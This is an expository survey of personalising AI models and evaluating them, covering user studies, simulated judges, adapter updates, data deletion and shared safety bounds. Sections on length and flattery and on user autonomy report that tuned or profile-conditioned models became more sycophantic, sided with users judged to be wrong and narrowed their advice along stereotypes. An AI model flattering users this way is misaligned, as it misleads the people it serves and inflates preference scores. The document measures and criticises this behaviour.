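Midjourney users can keep several profiles and build moodboards from uploaded pictures. The "stylize" setting, from 0 to 1,000, controls how strongly Midjourney applies a moodboard. In the test release of version 8, moodboard jobs took four times as long and cost four times as much as regular ones, according to Midjourney.

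Profiles can also work with later versions of a model. Midjourney's *Using the Website* lists version 7 profiles as compatible with version 8.2. Either a profile does not depend on one model's weights, or the company refits it from the stored ratings. Any service that keeps its users' ratings could refit profiles this way.

### One style for everything

Some methods push every image towards the same look. Salehi and colleagues tested FABRIC, which asks the user to like or dislike images over several rounds. FABRIC kept moving towards realistic, vibrant images, even for a user who had listed both "Realism" and "Vibrant Colors" as dislikes.

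An accurate profile can still apply a user's tastes where they are unwanted. A person who likes dreamy pastel landscapes, for example, may not want a pastel product photo. Keeping separate profiles for separate projects helps. A developer can check for the problem by generating images from very different prompts, with and without personalisation, and measuring whether the personalised images resemble each other more than the unpersonalised ones do.

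### Taste overriding the prompt

Maerten and colleagues instructed their language model to keep the content of each prompt unchanged, but it did not always do so. One prompt asked for houseplants on raw concrete walls. For one user, two separate runs moved the wall into a misty forest, and for another, both runs turned the scene into a city street. They present this repetition as evidence that the predictor captures stable tastes. It also shows that a taste score alone does not ensure that the requested content is kept.

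Salehi and colleagues saw rewritten prompts lose key concepts too. They found that ViPer stayed faithful to the prompt when β, the personalisation strength, was 1 or below, but Mo and colleagues found distorted objects when they ran it as a baseline. A strength slider lets the user correct such cases. The developer should also score how well each picture matches the original prompt. For PAT, personalisation barely changed this score, which fell from 0.2825 to 0.2813.

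### Rewarding general prettiness

A system can also win comparisons by making pictures that most people find attractive, but optimising for scores trained on pooled preferences does not reliably produce such pictures. When Maerten and colleagues optimised prompts for two of these scores, the results were oversaturated, and people preferred the original picture 58 per cent of the time for HPSv3 and 63 per cent for Q-Align. Pictures optimised for younger users were also more saturated, so the researchers suspect that general scores partly reflect the tastes of the groups that supplied most of the training data.

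Pictures that PAMELA made for other users still beat the unpersonalised ones, by about 45 per cent of its total gain in Elo points. Bai and colleagues found that PAT did not consistently improve four general scores, which suggests that its gain does not come only from making prettier images. They did not test it with another user's weights.

Mo and colleagues ran a test of that kind on PrefGen, swapping its three vectors between users one at a time. Similarity to the user's preferred style fell from 59.2 to 53.3 when they swapped the vector for the liked picture, but only to 58.3 and 59.0 for the two vectors from the language model. Yet a version trained without those two vectors scored only 45.0. They seem to help the generator use a reference picture, while most of the personal information comes from the picture itself.

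## Testing whether users prefer the personalised model

A fair test of whether a personalised model fits its user needs several comparisons, not just one with the base model, because each rules out a different explanation for a win.

| Personalised model compared with | What a win suggests |
|---|---|
| The base model | Something in the tuning helped |
| A model tuned on everybody's pooled feedback | The user's own feedback added something |
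| The base model with the user's profile in its prompt | Training achieved more than a description |
| The personalised model running on another user's state | The state fits this user better than it fits other people |

The comparison should be blind, and the judge should be the person whose feedback shaped the model. *Less Is Personal* (2026) also collects separate judgements of faithfulness to the task, consistency with the user's style and overall preference. An overall preference alone can hide the fact that a system matches the user's style better but does the task worse.

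### Which other user to borrow from

Using a random user's state as the control changes the topic as well as the person. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on the LaMP task of guessing which category a journalist's article belongs to. Their system compresses six of the journalist's past articles into eight vectors for a frozen language model.

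| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The journalist's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other journalists' articles with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar journalist's | 75.8% |
| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random journalist's | 69.2% |

Replacing a journalist's own history with a random one lowered the score by 10.1 points. But the model with the journalist's own history scored only 2.3 points higher than a model trained to work without histories. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from the harm that an irrelevant history does. Six category labels with no article text produced 86 per cent of that gap, so the model was mainly using the topics.

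Romanova and colleagues then trained on half the journalists and tested on both halves. For journalists in the training half, using their own history scored 3.2 points higher than using a similar journalist's. For the other half, the advantage was 0.65 points (95 per cent interval −1.1 to 2.2). A developer should therefore test on people whose data did not train the shared parameters, and compare each person's own state with one borrowed from someone who asks about similar things.

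In chat, the conversation itself can reveal who the user is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, therefore varies the profile and the preceding conversation independently, using matched and mismatched versions of each.

### PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues ran the first three comparisons in PRISM-X, published in May 2026. They invited back people who had rated responses for PRISM in 2023, and 530 participants from 52 countries took part. Each person compared four models:

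- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B;
- the same model tuned by DPO on all PRISM participants' feedback;
- a version tuned by P-DPO, which adds a learned soft prompt for each person;
- an untuned Llama with 8 or 70 billion weights and a description of the person in its prompt.

Each participant completed four sessions: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial issue and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each session they typed an opening message, saw responses from four anonymous models in random positions and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and gave the most they would pay for a week's subscription. The last four columns below show differences from the base model.

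| Model | Favourite first response | Rating | Rating, adjusted for length | "Personalised to me" | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +3.3 | +7.0 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −2.0 | −3.9 | −$0.22 |

Pooled feedback accounts for three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Personal tuning added about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, a statistically significant gain. The personally tuned model's lead over the pooled one was of borderline significance in first choices and not significant in the final rankings. Kirk and colleagues estimate from those rankings that a participant would place the personally tuned model above the pooled one 51 per cent of the time (interval 49 to 53 per cent), and above the base model 59 per cent of the time.

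Even the 1.5 points may not be due to a better fit to each participant. None of the four models used another participant's soft prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a participant's own soft prompt from any general benefit of training with P-DPO.

The fifth column suggests that asking people whether a response feels personal may be an unreliable test of personalisation. Participants thought the pooled model knew their preferences better than the base model did, though it had no information about them as individuals. They rated the prompted model lowest, even though it had such information. In 79 per cent of trials, the first response that felt most personal was also the one they liked most, so the question may largely measure liking.

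Participants' behaviour was a poor guide to their stated preferences. The model a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases.

### Length and flattery

Opening responses from the two tuned models averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57. After adjustment for length, pooled tuning had almost no advantage over the base model in first choices (odds ratio 1.02), while personal tuning kept a small one (1.14). In the final rankings, both had an adjusted odds ratio of 1.19, so there was no sign that personal tuning did better than pooled tuning.

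Adjusting for length may remove some of the real preference for the personalised model, because some people want longer answers and providing them is part of personalisation. People also talk longer to a model they like, so conversation length is partly a result of preference. A cleaner design would keep length the same across models, unless length is one of the preferences being tested.

Tuning also changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, was 0.50 points higher in the tuned models than in the other two. Relationship-seeking, where the model presents itself as a friend rather than a tool, was 0.63 points higher, and specificity was 0.46 points higher. With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity,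 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

If these associations are causal, the extra sycophancy and relationship-seeking together raised ratings by about 1.8 points, slightly more than personal tuning did. A developer who counts only wins could therefore mistake a more flattering model for a better-fitting one. Scoring these traits alongside preference takes little extra work.

Tests that last longer than an hour can also give different results. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the chatbot used a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of an intake survey or no personal information. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but they did not rate the personalised versions as more useful or competent, or feel closer to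 them. All three ratings rose over the five days in every group.

After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The memory version had no stored memories yet, so the instruction to personalise may have caused this. The trial covered only one topic and tested personalisation only through the prompt.

### Which methods people accept

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how useful and comfortable they found six sources of personalisation, and how much control each gave them. Methods that ask users openly averaged 74 out of 100, with stated preferences at about 76 and ratings of responses at 73. Methods that infer preferences averaged 53, with chat history at 64, demographics at 61, psychological traits at 50 and physiological signals at 36. Chat history, which the large commercial assistants rely on, lost points mainly on control and comfort.

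### How far PRISM-X generalises

The tuned models had 8 billion weights, and all the models were told to answer in about 50 words, which left little room for differences in structure or depth. Kirk and colleagues used simple prompts that they did not optimise, and they expect prompting to work better with frontier models. Prompting's last place is therefore weak evidence about how well it works in today's commercial assistants.

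The feedback was also two years old, though this may matter less than it seems, since 92 per cent of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still described them. Participants may also have returned to subjects they had discussed before. The pooled model had trained on those conversations and may already have suited them, which would shrink the gap between pooled and personal tuning.

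### Simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from that person's profile. It ranked the person's real conversations in one version, and in the other held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those. As a ceiling, they measured how often the model a person rated highest was also the one that person ranked first in the same session.

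| Measure | Real people | GPT-4o, real conversations | GPT-4o, its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the person's favourite (chance is 25%) | 69% | 40% | 32% |
| Agreement with the person's full ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Model shown first ranked best | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Model shown last ranked best | 29% | 15% | 7% |

The average simulated rankings closely matched the human ones, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between the models' estimated strengths. Errors about individuals largely cancel in an average. The simulation that held its own conversations did no better than ignoring the person and always naming the personally tuned model. The odds ratios from the human rankings imply that this guess would have been right about a third of the time. The version that judged real conversations also ranked pooled tuning above personal tuning, reversing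 the human order of the two models a developer would most want to compare.

As the simulated user, GPT-4o also tended to raise broad policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Its messages were polished and full of praise for the assistant. In human conversations, sycophancy from the user and from the model reinforced each other, but when the simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next reply.

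P-DPO's win rate over ordinary DPO was 62 to 66 per cent in the earlier simulated test and 51 per cent with the real participants. Bias in the simulation may not explain the whole difference, because the real test used new conversations and the simulated test was small, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Other studies find similar problems with language models as judges. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used the histories of 50 real users. Human judges found the personalised response no better than a generic one in 54.6 per cent of cases, while language models widely rated it better. The models also marked 20 to 40 per cent more personal facts as relevant to a request than people did. The human judges were not the users, so they too could have missed what a user would have liked.

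The result can depend on whether the evaluator sees the user's profile. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator without the profile preferred the unpersonalised response 62.5 per cent of the time. When it was shown the profile, that figure fell to 54.8 per cent, still a majority. Scrambling the profile removed more than half of the drop, so the evaluator was using the match between profile and response.

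Small changes in presentation can also change a simulated user's verdict. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) showed each pair in both orders, and the verdict depended on the order in 16.5 to 36.3 per cent of cases. For one pair of personas, rewording a description without changing its meaning raised that share from 49 to 73 per cent. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) surveyed 31 personalisation papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics and found that 18 used language models as judges, but only ten of those tested whether the judge was reliable.

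Simulators are improving. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-weight model to write messages that a judge could not tell from the real user's. When people were shown a real and a generated message from a PRISM chat, they took the generated one for the user's own 57 per cent of the time. Much larger models without this training, including GPT-5, still tended to sound like assistants. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, instead train on price movements in prediction markets, with competitive results on PRISM. However, a simulator can write like a user without making the same choices, so a developer needs to check the choices separately.

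Simulated results are still useful for finding bugs and for discarding methods that fail even under easy conditions. They can also show that a method learns a clearly stated taste, as the self-distillation runs did, but simulated win rates do not estimate how many real people would prefer the result. Where simulation is the only evidence, a lead of a few points over pooled tuning should count for very little. In tests of AI agents, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better on moderate ones, so a developer can't correct the scores by subtracting a constant.

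### A benchmark for personalised reward models

Reward models are easier to test than whole systems, because a benchmark needs only pairs of responses in which the better one is known. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 such pairs from questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came from a different user, along with about five points that the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to cover those points and another to avoid them.

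Gemini 3 Flash did best, choosing the right response in 72 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the subject, though it may have had an advantage in judging its own writing. Tuned versions of VPL scored between 58 and 67 per cent, and PAL scored about 50, no better than guessing, but the researchers had to adapt both methods because the benchmark has only one question per user.

Most of these scores are weak evidence of personalisation, because the models were not given the user's history. A model that reaches 76 per cent without it must be using something other than personal taste. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what the user wanted and what most people want. Their human ratings support this explanation, since even the rejected responses scored 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Adding the raw history to the prompt made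 general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original score.

Ma and colleagues also claim that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model will guide generation. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a model with half a billion weights, and to train that model by reinforcement learning. Another language model then scored the output against the same lists of wishes. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking by these scores was 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. For two earlier benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.14.

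With only six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers reply that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs, which makes each score precise but still leaves only six points to correlate. The result is compatible with Rezk and colleagues' finding that reward accuracy only weakly predicts the quality of generated text. A developer can use the benchmark to reject a poor reward model but still has to test the text generated using one that scores well.

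### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose personalisation makes users prefer a response with probability p, and the test should distinguish this from an even split. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power), the number of independent comparisons is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

For a true win rate of 55 per cent, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.42)², or about 1.95, and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives about 780.

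| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving a model's lead over an even split roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to confirm it. PRISM-X had about 2,000 sessions, which was enough to show that tuning beat the base model but far too few to confirm a 51 per cent win rate over pooled tuning.

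Answers from one person are not independent, because someone who likes the personalised style once will probably like it again. If each person makes m comparisons and the correlation between any two of that person's answers is ρ, the total has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The confidence interval in PReF's small human study was about twice as wide as it would have been if the answers were independent. This suggests roughly 0.2 as a plausible value for the correlation ρ, and the table applies that value to a 55 per cent win rate.

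| Comparisons per person | People | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 4 | 312 | 1,248 |
| 10 | 219 | 2,190 |
| 40 | 172 | 6,880 |

The test needs at least 156 people, however many comparisons each person makes. Beyond about ten comparisons per person, recruiting more people therefore helps more than lengthening the sessions. A pilot study can estimate ρ for the system being tested. The analysis must also account for the grouping of comparisons by person, for example by giving each person their own term in the statistical model or by resampling whole people when computing the interval.

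Tests in which each person sees only one version need more people, because differences between people add noise to the comparison. Akbulut and colleagues planned for three groups of 380 people so that they would have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations, after allowing for the number of outcomes they measured.

Given these numbers, a developer can't reliably test most users individually. At two and a half minutes per pair of long answers, 780 comparisons would take one person more than 32 hours. With 20 comparisons, a user must choose the personalised response at least 15 times for the result to be significant. If 1,000 users with no preference took that test, about 20 of them would appear to prefer the personalised model. A developer who wants estimates for individuals should fit all users in one model that pulls each person's win rate towards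 the average, more strongly for people who have answered less.

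## Updating, deleting and limiting personalised models

When a user who has always picked short answers picks a long one, the user's taste may have changed, or the question may have needed a long answer. Self-distillation soon adapted when a simulated user's preference reversed, but a method that adapts so quickly will also respond to a passing mood.

A developer can compare the two explanations by their odds. Suppose the user's current preference weights give the short answer an 80 per cent chance of being chosen, while weights for a changed taste would give the long answer the same chance. Each long choice then multiplies the odds of a change by four, and each short choice divides them by four. If one user in 20 changes taste in a given month, the odds start at 1 to 19. Three long choices in a row raise the probability of a change to 77 per cent, and a fourth raises it to 93 per cent. Choices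 from one afternoon may all have the same cause, so the developer should wait for the pattern to appear on several days or in several kinds of task.

A simpler rule gives older answers less weight in the fit. If an answer's weight halves with every ten new answers, even a long history counts for only about as much as 15 new answers. The fit then follows changes in the user's tastes but loses evidence about tastes that have stayed the same. While the evidence of a change is weak, the system can keep a new request in the prompt for the current conversation, or ask the user whether the request should apply from now on.

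### How later training overwrites earlier training

An adapter trained only on a user's latest data can forget what it learned before, because nothing in the training loss protects it. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) measured it by training one rank-8 LoRA on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples each: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. The table shows average accuracy over all three tasks. Drift is the KL divergence from the base model on a fixed set of prompts held out from training.

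| Model | Before training | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic | Final drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 52.2% | 43.8% | 32.0% | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 53.7% | 57.8% | 48.5% | 3.8 |

Gemma forgot the most. Its accuracy on bank statements fell from 54.7 to 31.0 per cent after it trained on science, while Qwen lost no accuracy on average. Training on arithmetic lowered all three models' accuracy on arithmetic itself, by 11 to 21 points. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have stopped writing out their working.

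Across both task orders, models that had drifted further tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.68). The link was strong in the original order and weak in the reverse one. After its first task, Gemma had drifted by 3.0, yet its average accuracy had risen by 12 points. Drift is therefore a reason to test a variant further, but not to reject it. The tasks were also standard benchmarks, which differ from each other far more than one person's emails do from month to month.

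### An update with a way back

If the service still has the user's history, it can avoid most forgetting by training a new adapter on old and new items together. On a server, a private adapter takes minutes at most to train, so this is affordable. A cautious update has five steps:

1. Set aside the newest tenth of the user's items and a tenth of the older ones.
2. Start from the shared LoRA and train on the rest. If the old items are gone, continue from the current adapter with a low learning rate and a penalty on drift from its present output.
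3. Compare the new revision with the current one on both held-out sets, and on general and safety prompts that are the same for every user.
4. Release the new revision only if it does better on the newest items and loses no more than a preset amount on the others.
5. Keep the old revision, and return to it if the user starts making longer edits or complaining more often.

Each user has so few held-out items that the individual check catches only large failures, so the developer should judge the update method on the combined results of many users. After a rollback, the developer also has to find the examples that caused the problem, or the next update will repeat it. Paula and colleagues leave automatic rollback, triggered by a drift threshold, to future work.

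### Why an adapter does not fit the next base model

In an adapter's update BAx, the matrix A responds to certain patterns in the internal vector x, and B determines what to add. Reordering the entries of a model's internal vectors and rearranging its weights to match leaves every output unchanged, but an adapter trained beforehand would read and write the wrong entries. Separately pretrained models differ in much more than the order of their entries, and *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) describes the obstacle to reusing an adapter across them as incompatible internal coordinates.

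An adapter trained on one model often will not load on a newer version. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-1.7B and its successor Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers instead of 28, uses a different kind of attention in three-quarters of them and has a vocabulary 63 per cent larger. A refresh of Qwen3-4B kept the same layout, so the old adapters loaded, but they scored 7.2 points below the old personal models on film tags. They also got wrong 23 per cent of the answers that the old models had got right. How much worse an old adapter performs depends on what the new model has since been trained on, as *ReLoRA* (2026) found with versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

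Text profiles carry over to a new model unchanged. So do preference weights, as long as the service keeps the network that computes the base reward functions, because that network scores finished text from any model.

### Moving adapters to a new model

When the base model is upgraded, the obvious solution is to retrain each user's adapter on their stored feedback. Chen and colleagues tested this on 19 people who had each tagged 92 to 251 films. On two Qwen upgrades, the retrained adapters scored 2.4 and 2.3 points above the old personal models. A general film-tagging adapter for the new model scored 15.4 and 12.1 points below the old personal models. But retraining requires the service to keep every user's feedback.

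Heirloom, an alternative to retraining, needs only the stored film descriptions. For each description, the old personal model gives each of the 15 tags a probability. The phone then unloads that model and trains an adapter for the new model to match those probabilities. Accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of retraining. On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving to a new 4-billion-weight model took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery. When no descriptions were stored, prompts written by the vendor or the new model recovered much of the accuracy, though generally less than the descriptions did. For headlines, retraining on the user's own texts worked better than Heirloom.

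*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses the new model to generate the inputs, guided by five real examples. A filter, trained alongside the original adapter, discards inputs that look artificial, and the old adapted model produces the answers. With adapters transferred from Llama 2 7B, the 13B version scored 43.4 per cent on 27 reasoning tasks, compared with 43.3 for the old adapted model and 37.9 for the new model alone. Each transfer took about ten hours on one GPU. That is reasonable for a company's adapter but not for a million personal ones, each of which would also need its own filter.

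*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) transfers an adapter from one base model to another without using any data. It finds the main directions of both models' weight matrices by singular value decomposition, fits a linear map between them and projects the adapter through it. The paper reports average gains over the base models of 0.85 per cent for transferred adapters and 0.98 per cent for newly trained ones, but the 16 results in its table average 0.67 and 1.32 per cent. Training helped most on a commonsense test with Llama 3.2 3B, where the newly trained adapter gained 7.7 per cent and the transferred one 0.2 per cent. There is therefore little evidence that the method works for adapters that substantially improve the base model. *LoRA-X* (2025) moves style adapters between versions of an image generator without further training, but only if the developer originally trained them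 in a restricted form.

Soft prompts are small enough for one network to convert them all. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on 2,000 of about 30,000 Amazon reviewers in 0.48 hours, compared with 24 hours for retraining every soft prompt. Training it on all the reviewers gave an error of 0.914 in predicting star ratings, compared with 0.941 from retraining the prompts. The network has 88 million weights and learns from everyone's ratings, so some of that gain may come from learning the task better rather than preserving individual taste.

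Once the developer has trained a hypernetwork for the new base model, the hypernetwork could also generate new adapters from stored profiles. P2P's timings suggest this would be fast, although they were measured on new users rather than during an upgrade. The table shows each method's published time scaled to a million users. Because the hardware and models differ, only large gaps between methods are meaningful.

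| Method | What the service must keep | GPU-hours for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining private LoRAs | Inputs and the user's labels or texts | 5,700 |
| Hypernetwork (P2P) | Profile or history | 170 |
| Heirloom | Old model and adapter, preferably with inputs | None on servers; under an hour on each phone |
| Trans-LoRA | Old model and adapter, five examples and a filter | 10 million |
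| Cross-LoRA | Old model's weights and adapter | 330,000, less if users share the decompositions |
| Soft-prompt conversion | Soft prompts and some users' data | About half an hour, plus a quick pass per user |

A service with permission to keep histories should retrain or regenerate its personalised models. Heirloom suits phones that keep the inputs but not the labels. With any method, the developer should count how many previously correct answers become wrong, because average accuracy can stay the same while individual users lose behaviour they rely on.

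### Deleting one user's data

To remove a private adapter, the service deletes the file along with its earlier revisions, backups, copies on serving machines and any version made for a newer base model. Deleting only the user's history isn't enough. When Chen and colleagues gave the old personal models the film descriptions those models had been trained on, they largely reproduced the users' own tags, so anyone with both the adapter and the descriptions could recover most of the deleted labels.

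As with LINEUP's factors, deleting a user's own state leaves that person's influence in any shared parameters, including MRM's base reward functions, hypernetworks and the network that converts soft prompts. Removing that influence exactly requires retraining without that person's data. A developer could reduce this work by dividing users into 20 groups, training separate base reward functions on each group and combining their scores. Deleting one user would then require repeating only about a twentieth of the training, but each set of functions would learn from fewer people and be more likely to miss rare tastes.

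Adapters can also reveal their training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular item was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Chen and colleagues warn that LoRA-tuned models are still vulnerable to such attacks. They did not run one, but their personal models predicted users' tags more often for films from the training history than for new films. Attackers look for this kind of difference, which overfitting makes larger.

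Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. In its simplest form, training has privacy level ε if adding or removing one item changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds can then correctly guess whether an item was in the training data at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73 per cent for ε = 1 and about 52 per cent for ε = 0.1. Training provides this guarantee by capping the influence of each item and adding random noise. The total noise needed depends little on the amount of data, so relative to the signal it is roughly 1,000 times larger with 20 examples than with 20,000. Shared parameters trained on many users can tolerate this noise, and for them the guarantee should cover all of a person's items at once. In a private adapter, the noise could obscure most of what was learned from the user.

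A more practical way to handle private adapters is to train them briefly, store them encrypted or on the user's own device, and load each one only for its owner. Per-Pcs doesn't meet the last condition because it builds new users' adapters from pieces of other users' adapters.

### What every variant should have in common

Personalisation should not change a model's answer to a sum or its refusal to help someone build a bomb. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose nested limits on what users can personalise. The law sets the outer limit, for example by banning incitement to genocide. Each provider then sets narrower limits, so one might allow a model with far-left or far-right politics and another might not. Within these limits, users choose freely, for instance the model's style and reading level.

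The preprint *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) specifies that the company providing the model must enforce the legal restrictions, that this company or the application's developer can add others, and that a user's preferences cannot override either kind. Rules can also require certain content, such as several viewpoints on a contested question.

Shared safety training is not enough to enforce these bounds, because an adapter changes how the safety-trained model behaves. A shared filter on requests and responses is separate from the per-user state, so no adapter update can weaken it. But a filter for dangerous content won't detect that a variant flatters its user or has become worse at reasoning.

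Testing each variant can find such faults, but it is slow. Generating 200 test responses of 200 tokens each takes about 30 seconds on a GPU that produces 40 at once, which can be longer than training the adapter. Even if all 200 are safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent. A developer could instead measure every variant's drift on a small set of prompts, then fully test those that have drifted furthest and a random sample of the rest. The developer needs to repeat the tests after each update.

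### The personalisation tax

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "personalization tax" to mean the general ability a model loses when it adapts to one person. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, tuned it on individual users' comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. Scores on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 per cent.

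The losses appeared on two datasets with simulated users, where at least one user disagreed with the others on 87 per cent of the comparisons in one and 100 per cent in the other. On summaries judged by real people, who disagreed on 49 per cent, safety and reasoning stayed largely stable. The simulated users also supplied thousands of comparisons each, far more than a real person would. Ranking accuracy only weakly predicts what a language model writes, so a reward model that ranks safe answers less reliably won't necessarily make the language model write unsafe ones. The study shows that the losses can be large, but not how large they would be for a typical user.

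Text about the user in the prompt can also lower accuracy. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models mathematics and knowledge questions along with an irrelevant user profile, and accuracy fell by up to 4.3 per cent. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, after being told who the user was, treated throwing a rock at a waterfall as harmful and answered a question wrongly.

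### User autonomy, flattery and narrowed views

Kirk and colleagues start by asking whose values a shared model should follow. Ordinary preference tuning often relies on fewer than 100 people working to a company's guidelines, and personalisation would give users more control over the values their model follows. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) also favours personalisation and argues that shared safety limits can keep its risks manageable.

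Some evidence supports the case for autonomy. In the study by Dong and colleagues, one simulated user agreed with the majority on only 33 per cent of comparisons. An individual reward model captured that user's preferences, but a pooled one did not. So the study, which also measured the tax, found that not personalising disadvantages people with unusual tastes.

The evidence on flattery is more direct. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with profiles and memories in the prompt. On Reddit stories where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the writer 67.5 per cent of the time, and adding a profile raised that by 19.5 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8 per cent of responses switched sides. Limiting personalisation would not remove all flattery, though,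 because sycophancy in the 530-person trial rose with pooled tuning as well as personal tuning.

Profiles also narrowed advice. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87 per cent of the options that would have been useful to the person when it had no profile, and 34 per cent when it had one. The models' omissions varied with traits such as gender and age, and often followed stereotypes. Someone may prefer a shorter, better-chosen list, and people's ratings of usefulness did not fall correspondingly. The test covered only single answers, so it can't show whether users' views narrow over months. Kirk and colleagues rely mainly on comparisons with social media and recommender systems for their discussion of that longer-term narrowing and of political polarisation.

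Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to check first whether it needed the personal information raised its score for avoiding irrelevant personal references from 16 to 91 out of 100. But the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 31 to 39 per cent, compared with 83 per cent when it had no personal information. Profiles caused far more irrelevant references than retrieved memories did, so a system should leave the profile out of the prompt unless the request calls for it.

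Much of the disagreement is about whether a user would, on reflection, endorse the preferences the system has learned. Kirk and colleagues do not assume that users would, especially when a system infers preferences from behaviour. Ratings can't settle this, because people rate only what they see. A system that has stopped showing someone opposing arguments, or long answers, gets no evidence that the person would now welcome them. Occasionally offering an unpersonalised response beside the personalised one would provide that evidence, but the user would have one more comparison to make.
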